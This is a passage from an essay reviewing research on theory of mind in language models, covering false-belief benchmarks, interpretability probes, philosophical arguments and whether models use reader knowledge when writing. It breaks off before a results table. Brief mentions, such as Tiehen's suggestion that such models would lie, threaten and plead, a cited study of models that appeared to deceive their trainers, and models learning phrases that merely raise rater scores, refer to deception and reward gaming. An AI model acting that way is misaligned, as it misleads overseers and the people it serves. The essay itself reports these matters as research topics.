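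Within weeks, the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the stories could make the model fail. When he made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, the model still predicted that she would believe the label. In a reply quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski pointed out that Ullman had chosen two of the 40 tasks and written eight true-belief scenarios. Eight scenarios can't show how often the model fails, but they show that it could give the expected answer to the original story without taking account of what the character could see.

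Kosinski used much stricter scoring in the version he published in 2024. Each task combined a false-belief story with three true-belief controls and reversed versions of all four, and a model had to get all eight right. The November 2022 model now solved only 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, which Hu and colleagues note is comparable to the performance of six-year-old children. The strict rule explains part of the older model's drop, because a model that got each scenario right 82% of the time, independently of the others, would get all eight right only about 20% of the time.

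James Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people on a broader set of tests in 2024. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, hints, irony and stories about misdirection, but did worse at recognising a faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful without knowing it. For example, someone might insult a friend's new curtains because they assume the previous owner chose them. When asked whether the speaker knew, GPT-4 tended to answer that it couldn't tell from the story. It did well when the researchers asked whether the speaker was more likely to have known or not. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, seemed to beat people on this test, but further checks suggested that it tended to assume speakers were ignorant.

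### Why scores can mislead

Changing the names and objects in a story doesn't make it new if the plot is familiar. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Sally-Anne* that models may have been trained on so many similar tasks that they can rely on the story's structure and verbal cues. For instance, a model could learn that when somebody moves an object while a character is away, the answer is usually the first location.

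Questions can also be easier than they look. In *Beyond Belief Nesting*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a question about where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks a cake is. If all four saw the cake's last move and knew that the others had seen it, the answer is where the cake is now. The researchers examined Hi-ToM, a popular benchmark with up to four levels of belief, and found that only three of its 120 four-level questions needed a different event in the story to settle each level. For 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a simpler question or the object's true location.

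A model may also pass theory-of-mind tests by using a more general skill. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that part of a model's network that helps it reason about false beliefs responds similarly when the task is about outdated photographs, which involve nobody's beliefs. Whether this counts as theory of mind depends on how the term is defined.

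A failure can be just as hard to interpret as a success. GPT-4 had trouble with faux pas because it was cautious about committing to an answer. In Ullman's example, a model might have learned that people believe what they see, but still answer wrongly because it fails to infer from "transparent" that the popcorn is visible through the bag.

### What 41 models learned from text

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same 192 passages to 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and compared them with the 613 people whose answers were kept in the GPT-3 study. Fourteen models (34%) reliably took account of whether the character had seen the object move. The average score was 56.4%, a little above the 50% expected from guessing. The best model scored 74.5%, the same as GPT-3 in the earlier study.

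Larger models tended to do better, with scores rising by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable connections in a network. Once the researchers accounted for size, neither the amount of training text nor whether a model had learned to follow instructions made a clear difference. But the best score came from OLMo 2, a model with 13 billion parameters, and none of the seven larger models they tested separately did better. These results don't suggest that size alone would close the gap with people.

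The best model's probabilities explained 26% of the variation in people's answers across the stories. Some of the rest is probably chance, since 613 people spread over 192 passages is only about three per passage. But for every model, the character's knowledge still helped predict people's answers after the researchers accounted for the model's probabilities. People seem to use something that these models did not learn from text.

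The models came much closer to people on a smaller effect. People and models were both more likely to name the original container after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". The size of the human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. People often say that someone "thinks" something when they suspect it is false, and a model can learn this from how writers use the word. Working out what John missed while he was away requires keeping track of the situation, which the researchers suggest is harder to learn from the statistics of language.

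These results come from fairly small models. The study left out the strongest commercial models because their makers don't disclose enough about their training, so it doesn't show the limit of what a model can learn from text.

### What models could do by late 2025

Tong and colleagues tested 22 models from July 2023 to late 2025 on 8,513 multiple-choice questions. The Llama 2 models scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max scored above 80%. Scores on older kinds of task bunched near 100%, so those tasks are of little use for comparing the best models.

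Some of the remaining mistakes are ones that few children would make. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on questions about emotions that a character hides, but only 62% on whether someone who hasn't looked at something can know about it. The median score on questions about what another person perceives was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so the models must have been making systematic mistakes.

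The study reports how often two trained annotators agreed about an answer, but it has no ordinary human score for comparison. GPT-5.1 helped generate most of the questions and then took the test, although people checked the questions and corrected or removed faulty ones.

In a game, a model can do better by using its predictions about somebody else. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 2,099 copies of models from four families play two games and compared them with 251 people. In one of these, the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Each player was the employee for 150 rounds, and the employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect.

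People earned an average of 0.545 points per round, GPT-5 earned 0.533, and GPT-4.1 earned only 0.371. GPT-4.1 shirked about 95% of the time, which made it easy to predict. When the researchers had it predict the employer's move first and based its choice on that prediction, its score rose to 0.556. It could predict the employer better than chance, but hadn't been using this ability well. The same procedure also raised the score of Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though its predictions were worse than chance, so a better score doesn't always mean a better understanding of the opponent.

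In the other game, rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 did better than the human average against programs at three levels of sophistication. It did best against the most sophisticated program, while people did slightly worse as the programs improved. However, people had only three seconds for each move, and the programs followed rules much simpler than a human mind. The researchers collected the models' data between August and October 2025, so the results don't cover models from 2026.

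### Irony and what the listener knows

Irony is closer to a writer's problem, because it works only if the audience sees that the speaker doesn't mean the words. Guo, Sun and Guan (2026), in *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, compared 300 people with ten models or model settings, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They wrote 14 versions of each of ten short stories. In one, Amy and Cathy often sing off key in an opera, and Amy tells Cathy afterwards, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." The participants answered five kinds of question, with the following average accuracy:

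| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| What does the speaker really believe? | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| What does the speaker want the listener to believe? | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| What will the listener conclude? | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| What does the speaker expect the listener to conclude? | 76.0% | 84.1% |

The models did better than people on every question except whether the remark was ironic, partly because they were too quick to call it ironic. When Amy sang well and only Cathy went off key in a solo, the models' average irony rating was at least 0.93 out of 1. People's ratings rose more gradually and reached 0.85 only for a disastrous performance. A statistical analysis that separates the ability to detect irony from the tendency to answer "ironic" found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than people at telling ironic remarks from sincere ones.

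Eagerness doesn't explain everything. In another version, Amy makes the same remark to a strict director who might dismiss her, and the story says she wants to avoid blame, so the remark is now a lie. The models' rating of how much she wanted to create a good impression rose from 0.14 to 0.91, while people's rose from 0.25 to 0.75. But the models' irony ratings fell much less than people's did. The models' ratings also changed only slightly when Amy spoke to Bob, who had missed the show and knew nothing about it. Bob can't recognise the irony because the bad performance isn't common ground.

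This kind of mistake could spoil an ironic essay, much as people misjudged how their sarcastic emails would come across. However, the study measured understanding rather than writing, and it used only ten basic stories, translated into Chinese. The researchers also asked for all five judgements at once, and a model might judge irony differently if that were the only question.

### Models from the second half of 2026

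In October 2026, a review, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), concluded that models match people on static tests of theory of mind. Harder tests give a less flattering picture even of recent models. You and colleagues built a benchmark called HOPTOM, in which each level of belief depends on a different event. A question about what Amy thinks Ben thinks therefore can't be answered from one event that they both saw. The researchers asked for open-ended answers, which makes a lucky guess less likely than in a multiple-choice test. When they prompted four models to answer directly, the percentages of correct answers were:

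| Model | One level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

In a small pilot, people did badly too. They got about 9% of the four- and five-level questions right, though they could not reread the stories as they answered. On four-level questions, they got 41.7% right when a shortcut was available and 6.7% when each level depended on a different event. People who communicate well evidently struggle to keep such long chains in mind, so a model's poor score at four levels is weak evidence about whether it could write well. The drop between one and two levels matters more, because a writer often has to consider what readers will think the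 writer believes.

The models sometimes understood the story but still answered incorrectly. In a further test, You and colleagues had each model list who saw or learned what, then used an ordinary computer program to work out the answers. With this method, GPT-6 Sol got 78.4% of the questions about the written stories right, compared with 58.0% when it reasoned step by step by itself. The model could extract most of the necessary information but had trouble combining it.

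*From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) found a different weakness in Claude Opus 5.5. In one set of tasks, Claude answered 99.0% of questions about the facts correctly, but only 75.8% about who had access to which evidence and 71.2% about what people believed. When the researchers told it who had access, its score on beliefs rose to 92.3%. It was especially likely to make mistakes when someone had received no new evidence and should have kept an old belief, as Sean does. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 94.7% on beliefs without this help, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.4%.

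The ranking changed in another set of tasks. Claude got every belief question right, Gemini got 97.0% and GPT-6.1 Sol got 92.8%. Even a recent model's score for working out beliefs can therefore depend heavily on the kind of situation. The scores don't measure whether a model acts on the beliefs it infers.

### Readers whom nobody describes

The story about Sean contains everything a model needs to work out his belief, including the fact that he left the room. The final sentence makes clear that his belief about the book is the one that matters. An essayist isn't told what readers missed at school, which politicians they recognise or what they assume about shared birthdays, and also has to decide which of readers' countless beliefs matter to the essay.

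Rocca and colleagues, who work at Google, come closer to this situation with a game in which two copies of a model must choose the same word without communicating. Suppose that one player is a baker, the other is a chemist, and the words are "bread", "flask", "recipe" and "house". The best choice depends on what the players know about each other:

- If each knows the other's profession, "recipe" is a sensible choice because it has some connection with both.
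- If only the baker knows the other player's profession, the baker should choose "flask". The chemist doesn't know that the other player is a baker and has no reason to choose "bread".
- If neither knows the other's profession, both should ignore their own and choose the ordinary word "house".

The researchers tested 14 models with ten sets of words. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always made the expected choice, whether both players or only one knew the other's profession. Most of the other models succeeded in only 20% to 30% of games when just one player knew. They often failed because the player who knew more didn't allow for the other's ignorance.

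The models did worst when neither player knew anything about the other. With ordinary prompts, almost all of them failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. When prompted to think about who the other player was and what they knew, most coordinated in 10% to 30% of games. They usually went wrong by choosing the word connected with their own player's profession. The people who tapped songs on a table made a similar mistake when they assumed that listeners could hear the tune.

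No people played the word game, so it isn't clear how often people would have found the expected answer. Each result is also based on only ten games per model for each prompt. And writers usually know more about their audience than these players knew about each other. An essayist writing for a gardening magazine can assume that most readers know what compost is, but has much weaker clues about whether they have heard of David Mamet.

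## What would make a model's theory of mind genuine?

A high score on a false-belief test shows that a model gives the right answers, but people disagree about whether that is enough for theory of mind. Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two uses of the term. Some researchers mean the ability to give the answers that people give, while others mean the mental process by which people reach them. Multiplication has the same ambiguity. A program with a stored table of products can answer every problem in the table, but it hasn't learned to multiply. Adding each problem it fails to the table would raise its score without teaching it to multiply.

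Their other example is a robot that takes the mirror test. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and watches whether they touch their forehead when they see their reflection. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, though the test might still be a good one for children.

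Hu and colleagues think researchers should ask whether models use the same computations as people. A writer may not need to meet that standard, since there could be more than one good way to keep track of a reader. For the argument about writing, it helps to separate three standards:

- Matching behaviour: the model gives the answers that people would give.
- Representing beliefs: the model reaches its answers by representing what the other person believes, whether or not people do it the same way.
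- Having mental states about mental states: the model has beliefs or intentions of its own, and some of them are about what other people believe or intend.

Test scores bear directly only on behaviour. To find out whether a model represents beliefs, researchers have to look inside the network.

### Reading a belief from a network

A language model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, and parts called attention heads carry information from one token to another. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict some fact about the text from these numbers. A linear probe calculates

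P(the statement is true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of numbers and w·x is a weighted sum of them. The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples without changing the language model.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used probes on stories about false beliefs. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement about what was in the pitcher. They trained probes on every attention head of Mistral-7B, a small open model, to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

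Probes on many attention heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor would believe it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

A linear probe is too simple to work out Noor's belief by itself. Suppose a head recorded only whether the statement was true and whether Noor saw the swap. She believes the statement if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she didn't. A weighted sum of the two facts can get at most three of the four combinations right. So the best heads probably carried something closer to Noor's belief, which the network had already worked out.

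Even so, a successful probe shows only that the network contains the information. The numbers the probe reads may encode what Noor believes without affecting the model's answer. To find out whether they affect it, researchers have to change the numbers and see whether the answer changes.

Zhu and colleagues did this by pushing the most informative heads in a chosen direction while the model answered questions about what the characters believed. They tried several directions, with the following percentages of correct answers:

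| Model and direction of the push | False-belief stories | True-belief stories | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no push | 33 | 95 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, random | 33 | 97 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, "the character believes it" | 30 | 96 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B, "it is false" | 49 | 84 | 41 |
| Mistral-7B, "the character believes it and it is false" | 66 | 85 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, no push | 47 | 73 | 37 |
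| DeepSeek-7B, "the character believes it and it is false" | 74 | 63 | 38 |

The last push doubled Mistral's score on false-belief stories, while a random push of the same kind had no effect. This is good evidence that the representation affects Mistral's answers. The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker, because its score rose on false-belief stories but fell on true-belief ones, and it got both versions of a story right barely more often than before. The push may have made DeepSeek give the outdated answer more often, whatever the character had seen.

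The same push also helped Mistral predict what characters with false beliefs would do, raising its score from 30% to 40%. This suggests that one representation contributes to predictions about both beliefs and actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports evidence that belief representations become more reliable with model size and with training to follow instructions.

### Tracing an answer back to its source

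Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, tried to work out the whole procedure that a model follows. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers concluded that Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, finds the answer roughly as follows:

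1. It labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for Carla and the cup together with the label "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model brings their labels to the end of the prompt. These match the labels stored at "coffee", which lets the model retrieve "second drink".
4. It uses that label to find the word "coffee" and gives it as the answer.

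The researchers call steps 3 and 4 "lookbacks", because the model goes back for information when it needs it.

To test this account, the researchers paired stories and copied part of the network's state from one to the other. Suppose the original story mentions beer and then coffee, and the right answer is coffee. The other story has different drinks and reverses the order of the characters, so its right answer is its first drink, tea. When the researchers copied the state at the final token from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea" to the question about the original story. When they copied it from a layer between the 34th and the 52nd, the model answered "beer".

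Beer is the wrong answer to both questions, but it is the first drink in the original story. The result makes sense if the middle layers hold a label meaning "first drink" and the later layers hold the drink itself. A mere association between Carla and coffee would not explain the answer "beer".

Other versions of the story specified whether one character could observe the other. If Bob could not see Carla's actions, the model answered "unknown" when asked what he believed was in her cup. Copying in the representation of a sentence saying that he could see them made the model name the drink instead. The model therefore uses information about what a character can see, which is closer to theory of mind than remembering who filled which container.

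Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, and in the smaller Qwen2.5-14B. But each experiment used only 80 samples, all of which the model had answered correctly. The prompt also told the model to track each character's beliefs and explained when a belief forms. The main stories are about ignorance more than false belief, since a character who misses an action has no belief about that container. None of the three models could consistently handle information about who saw whom when a story had three characters. A less complete test on the stories that Zhu and colleagues used, which do involve false beliefs, suggested a similar mechanism, but the network stored the information differently.

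### Beliefs, photographs and Python

Studies from 2026 used smaller models but tested more directly how a model distinguishes a belief from a fact. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that one part of the network's state holds a colour, and another part, active when the model processes the question, selects whether the answer comes from Anna's belief or from reality.

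When the researchers copied in the selecting part from an unrelated text about a belief, the model switched in every case from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and never gave the colour from the unrelated text. Removing the selecting part from OLMo-2-7B reduced its accuracy on questions about belief from 95.6% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

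Steele and colleagues also give an example of why a probe isn't enough. A probe at the colour word could identify with perfect accuracy whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the sentence about reality. But when the researchers altered the part of the model's state there that controls which colour it gives, answers about reality changed almost as much as answers about belief. Anyone relying on the probe alone would have looked for the distinction in the wrong place.

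The mechanism may not be specific to beliefs. According to Steele and colleagues, a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), shows that models also use it for counterfactual, fictional and past situations. Sahin and colleagues' work on outdated photographs also suggests that it is more general, and they tested computer code too. In Python, `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of a list. The copy keeps its old contents when the original changes, much as Sean still thinks his book is in the box. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.

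Many of the same attention heads mattered for beliefs, photographs and code. Pushing those heads in a direction found from photographs shifted answers about beliefs 11% more than a direction found from the belief stories, and a direction found from code had 75% of that effect. Transfer was weaker in some other cases, such as 23% from code to photographs.

In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs. Researchers usually interpret this as evidence that people have dedicated machinery for thinking about minds. If so, these models probably work differently. But Sahin and colleagues caution that they may have missed other parts of the network that are specific to beliefs.

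*Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that investigates how other models work. The system found attention heads with separate roles for world knowledge, personal beliefs and attributed beliefs. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings about shared mechanisms, because those came from different tasks. The system also traced how the heads formed during the pretraining of Pythia-1B, a very small model. If that is right, predicting text can be enough to produce these heads, without any training on people's reactions.

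A general-purpose mechanism could still help an essayist keep what readers think separate from what is true, even if it would also separate what an old photograph shows from how things are now. The more serious limitation is that these stories say what the characters saw or believed, while an essayist usually doesn't know the readers and has to infer what they think.

### A chatbot's picture of its user

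A chatbot often has to infer things about its user from indirect clues. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes TalkTuner, an interface that displays, next to the conversation, the chatbot's current internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a level of confidence. The user can change an estimate, for example by setting their gender to male with 100% confidence, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer to match.

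Of these studies, this one comes closest to finding an implicit audience model, since the chatbot's estimates of a real reader's traits affect what it writes for them. But fixing an estimate at 100% may affect the answer more than the chatbot's own, less certain estimate would. The four traits are also a crude guide to what a reader believes. For example, a university degree makes it only a little more likely that a reader knows David Mamet's plays.

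In a more relevant experiment, researchers would look for a representation of whether the user already knows the birthday puzzle. If they changed only that representation, a chatbot with a useful model of its audience should keep the sentence about 253 pairs for Ana and cut it for Ben, who already knows the puzzle.

### An argument that models can't have theory of mind

The philosopher Justin Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that no amount of success on these tests would be enough. A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as asserting, promising or requesting. His argument has three premises:

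1. A system can't learn about causes from statistics alone. It has to start with some causal assumptions, and standard language models don't.
2. Theory of mind is a causal theory. It consists of principles such as "belief and desire combine to cause action".
3. To perform a speech act, a speaker must have an intention about other people's mental states. Someone who asserts that it is raining intends the listener to believe it, partly by recognising that intention.

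Tiehen concludes from the first two premises that language models lack theory of mind and have no concept of belief. The third premise then implies that they can't assert anything. He denies that models can have intentions about what somebody thinks, but he doesn't deny that they have other intentions.

The first premise comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates it with church records from Murcia in Spain, where the chance of rain on any day was 71% higher if the church had held prayers for rain within the past month. The economists who studied the records think that droughts explain the pattern, because they lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain. In Pearl's notation,

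P(rain | prayer) > P(rain), but P(rain | do(prayer)) = P(rain)

The "do" means that somebody intervenes and makes the prayer happen, whatever the weather. A table of prayers and rainfall can't show whether prayer causes rain or drought causes both.

This is the weakest premise when applied to language models, because their training data is not much like that table. It includes reports of experiments, instructions for repairing boilers and explanations of why correlations mislead. The people who wrote these texts had intervened in the world or learned from others who had. Tiehen could reply that a model learns only how people use the word "cause", but then his objection no longer depends on Pearl's result. It becomes the older dispute about Bender and Koller's octopus, and whether anyone can learn what words mean from text alone.

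Post-training weakens the premise further. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the consequences of its own outputs, which is a form of intervention. When its scores reflect human ratings, those consequences include people's reactions. The model may still learn only that certain phrases raise its score, not that they do so by changing what a rater thinks.

The second premise is also open to doubt. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) lists three main accounts of how people understand other minds. The first is that people use a theory. The second is that they simulate others, asking what they themselves would do with the other person's beliefs and desires. The third proposes a specialised module in the brain. Tiehen sets simulation aside and says that readers who reject the theory view can treat his conclusion as conditional on that view.

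He also has to explain why models do well on theory-of-mind tests. He suggests that they learn how words such as "belief" and "desire" are used together, which they can observe directly, without needing to infer the hidden states that the words describe. The intervention studies count against a simple version of this. The models that Prakash and colleagues studied retrieved answers using abstract labels, and those that Sahin and colleagues tested used many of the same heads for Python code with no mental vocabulary.

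Tiehen also offers a behavioural test. If models had theory of mind, he says, they would constantly use it to achieve their goals by lying, threatening and pleading. He thinks there is little evidence that they do, though he grants that a 2024 study of models that appeared to deceive their trainers is relevant. But a model that can predict people might have no goal that requires manipulating them, or might have been trained not to manipulate them. It might also fail to use its ability to predict, as GPT-4.1 did in the inspection game until researchers prompted it to predict its opponent's behaviour first.

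### The functionalist reply

A better reply comes from functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays. In Tiehen's own simple example, bodily damage causes pain, pain causes anxiety and anxiety causes nail-biting. "Pain" then refers to whatever state results from damage and leads to anxiety.

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects, and a creature can be in such a state without understanding the theory that defines it. A functionalist could say the same about beliefs about beliefs. To have a belief about a reader's beliefs, a model would need an internal state that changes with evidence about what the reader has seen, helps to predict what the reader will do, and guides what the model writes. The model wouldn't need a general theory of causation.

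Tiehen would answer that nobody can have a belief about a belief without the concept of belief, which requires understanding causes. For a functionalist, however, having a concept is also a matter of what a system can do with it. On this view, a model needs nothing more to have the concept of belief if it adjusts its view of what readers believe in the right circumstances and acts on that view appropriately.

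This reply makes the question one for experiments, which so far have found only part of the required role. The models that Prakash and colleagues tested use information about what a character can see, and the push that Zhu and colleagues applied changed predictions of both beliefs and actions. But Steele and colleagues cite a proposal by Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein that an internal state should count as a belief only if it is accurate, coherent, uniform and used. Llama stored the same kind of information differently in two sets of stories, which raises doubts about uniformity. None of these experiments shows a model choosing words because of the belief they would produce in a reader, which Tiehen's account of assertion requires.

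Some philosophers would ask for less. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel propose that a speaker needs only an objective, not an intention. Tiehen would accept this as long as the objective is about the listener's beliefs. Others think an assertion expresses the speaker's own belief and need not aim to influence anyone else's. Tiehen concedes his argument may not work against that view, and that models might be capable of a simpler "proto-assertion".

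### Which standard does writing require?

A model that could predict every reader's reaction to every possible joke would be able to write for them, whatever method it used. In that sense, matching behaviour would be enough. But a table of old jokes and reactions doesn't cover a new joke for a new reader. To write such jokes reliably without outside help, a model needs some internal state that represents what the reader knows, and its choice of words has to depend on that state. So step 2 of the argument about writing requires the model to represent beliefs, though not necessarily as people do.

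It is much less clear that a funny writer needs mental states about mental states. If a model predicts that a reader knows Mamet's reputation and will enjoy the panhandler's reply, the joke can work whether or not the model intends anything by it. The philosophical dispute affects whether the model is telling a joke or only producing the words of one.

The effect of irony depends on whether readers attribute an intention to the author, not on whether the author had one, so irony is only an apparent exception. A reader who thinks a person wrote an ironic column may enjoy it even if a model wrote it and intended nothing. Another reader may take the same column literally because they know a model wrote it and think models can't mean anything.

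Whether it matters that someone asserted an insight depends on what the writer asks the reader to accept. Ana can check the argument about birthdays herself, so it doesn't matter whether anyone asserted it. But to accept an essay about what it is like to lose a parent, she has to trust that somebody went through it. If a model wrote the essay and Tiehen is right, there is no assertion for her to trust.

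## Do models use what they know about a reader when they write?

Most theory-of-mind tests give a model a story and ask what somebody believes, and the question itself shows that the belief matters. A writer has to keep the reader in mind without that help. Similarly, a host who would answer correctly if asked about a guest's vegetarian diet can still absent-mindedly serve the guest beef stew. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this the "knowing-doing gap", because what models predict about other people doesn't consistently match how the models act.

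### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, measured this gap with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what Mary can see, so a model has to work out that she can't see into the can. It then answers three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
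2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
3. Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

The right answers are that she is unaware, that she will pay and that paying was reasonable. All three depend on her ignorance, but only the first question asks about it. Language models wrote the stories, and the researchers kept the third or so that three human annotators approved in every respect. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the 21 models in the study's 2026 revision:

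| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Guessing would give 50% on each question, so a score of 15% means that GPT-4o kept making the same mistake, judging Mary as if she knew about the mould. Some of these errors may come from the wording, since "reasonable" could mean "wise, given the facts". The behaviour question has no such ambiguity. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control instead of offering to help. It gave the same answer after reasoning step by step, because its reasoning never considered that the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

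The researchers then added the awareness question and the model's own answer to the prompt. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o also improved, but got only 42.2% of the judgements right. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference to either model. Claude's earlier errors evidently came mostly from failing to recognise that information it already had was relevant. In *Mind Your Theory*, Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) similarly divide theory of mind into two steps. The first is deciding whether to think about other minds, and how deeply, and the second is drawing the right conclusion. They argue that most work on language models neglects the first.

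In 2023, before SimpleToM, Pei Zhou and colleagues tested whether models act on what they infer about others. SimpleToM's advantage is that all three of its questions depend on the same fact about the same character. The newest model it covers is GPT-5, from August 2025, which did worse on both applied questions than o1-preview had a year earlier. Progress was therefore uneven, and the results don't show whether models from 2026 have closed the gap.

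### Predicting rock without playing paper

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken because they test only half of the ability. They test whether a model can predict what others will do ("literal" theory of mind) but not whether it adapts accordingly ("functional" theory of mind). Psychologists can usually test people on the first and assume the second, because people tend to reason consistently from one question to the next. Models are less consistent. A LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 and people 87.5, under strict scoring, on a test that asks about the same belief in several ways. The best score in 2023 was 12.3, so models have improved a great deal, but they still get some versions of a question right and others wrong.

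Riemer and colleagues separated the two abilities with rock-paper-scissors. A model played 100 rounds against an opponent that always made the same move, such as rock. They measured literal theory of mind by asking the model to predict the opponent's next move, and functional theory of mind by how much the model lost through poor play:

Regret per round = (1/100) × Σ (best possible score − actual score)

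A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Someone who always answers rock with paper has a regret of 0. A random player has an average score of 0 and a regret of 1.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B, pretrained | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat version | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
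| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

The pretrained Llama correctly predicted its opponent's next move almost every time but still played about as well as a random player. Riemer and colleagues point out that predicting the next move in a sequence is close to what pretraining rewards, while choosing a good reply is not.

A model can also fail when it has perfect information. When the researchers told Llama 3 70B the opponent's next move, its regret was still 0.24. The simple program did better, though it had to learn everything through play. If the same happens in writing, an accurate description of the reader won't be enough for a model to write well for them.

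DeepSeek-R1, which was post-trained to reason before answering, showed the opposite pattern, playing almost perfectly but predicting badly. Against an opponent that reacted to its moves, however, its regret rose to 0.91, so its skill was narrow. These models are also old. In experiments by Sohail and colleagues, GPT-5 scored above the human average at this game when it played more sophisticated programs.

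Riemer and colleagues accept that literal theory of mind is sometimes enough, as when a person uses the model's predictions to make a decision. An editor could ask a model what nurses are likely to know about a new drug and then write the article herself. Riemer and colleagues also deny that functional theory of mind requires an explicit description of the other person. On their view, a model that reliably fits its prose to readers would have the ability that matters, even if it answered questions about those readers badly.

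### Making Olivia believe something

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, turned the false-belief task around in June 2026. Instead of asking what a character believes, they gave the model a belief to produce. One goal is that Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room, while she is really in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception. A solution takes three steps:

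1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, where she sees it.
2. Move Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to reception while she isn't there to see.

The model could move people and objects between rooms, put objects in containers and change their settings, but it couldn't tell anyone anything. Some goals concerned beliefs about beliefs, and some combined up to three separate goals. The researchers set 120 goals in each of five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception. This made 600 tasks, and 440 of them required at least one false belief.

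For comparison, 40 people attempted 15 tasks each, so every task had one human attempt. They had first passed two practice tasks, and they worked by dragging pictures around a screen, because people had done unexpectedly badly in a text-only pilot. For the models, the researchers also turned each task into a story with questions about who believed what, and a model had to answer every question correctly to pass. The percentages of tasks passed, calculated from the published results, were:

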